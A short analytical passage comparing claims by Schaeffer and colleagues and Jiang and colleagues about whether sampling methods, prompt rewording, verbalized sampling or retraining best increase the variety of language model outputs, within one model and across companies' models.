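Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that preserving variety without effort from users requires more general solutions in training. Jiang and colleagues make a milder claim in another version of their paper, where they describe sampling methods as an important part of the solution and training as another crucial part.

Researchers can reduce repetition without retraining a model. Rewording, verbalized sampling and mixed-language reasoning all increased variety in unchanged models. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training.

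The milder claim has more support. Most people won't ask for five answers with probabilities when they want a slogan, so a method that depends on users doing so won't change most conversations. But a company could make variety the default without retraining the model, by adding such instructions to its system prompt or rewriting requests before the model receives them.

The evidence is much weaker for making companies' models differ from one another in their ideas. Rewording the prompt barely separated the models' average answers, and researchers haven't yet tested whether verbalized sampling, mixed-language reasoning or variety-preserving training would separate them. A developer who wanted a distinctive model would probably have to train it to favour different ideas, because a temperature setting can't give it new favourites and every other company can copy a prompt that works.
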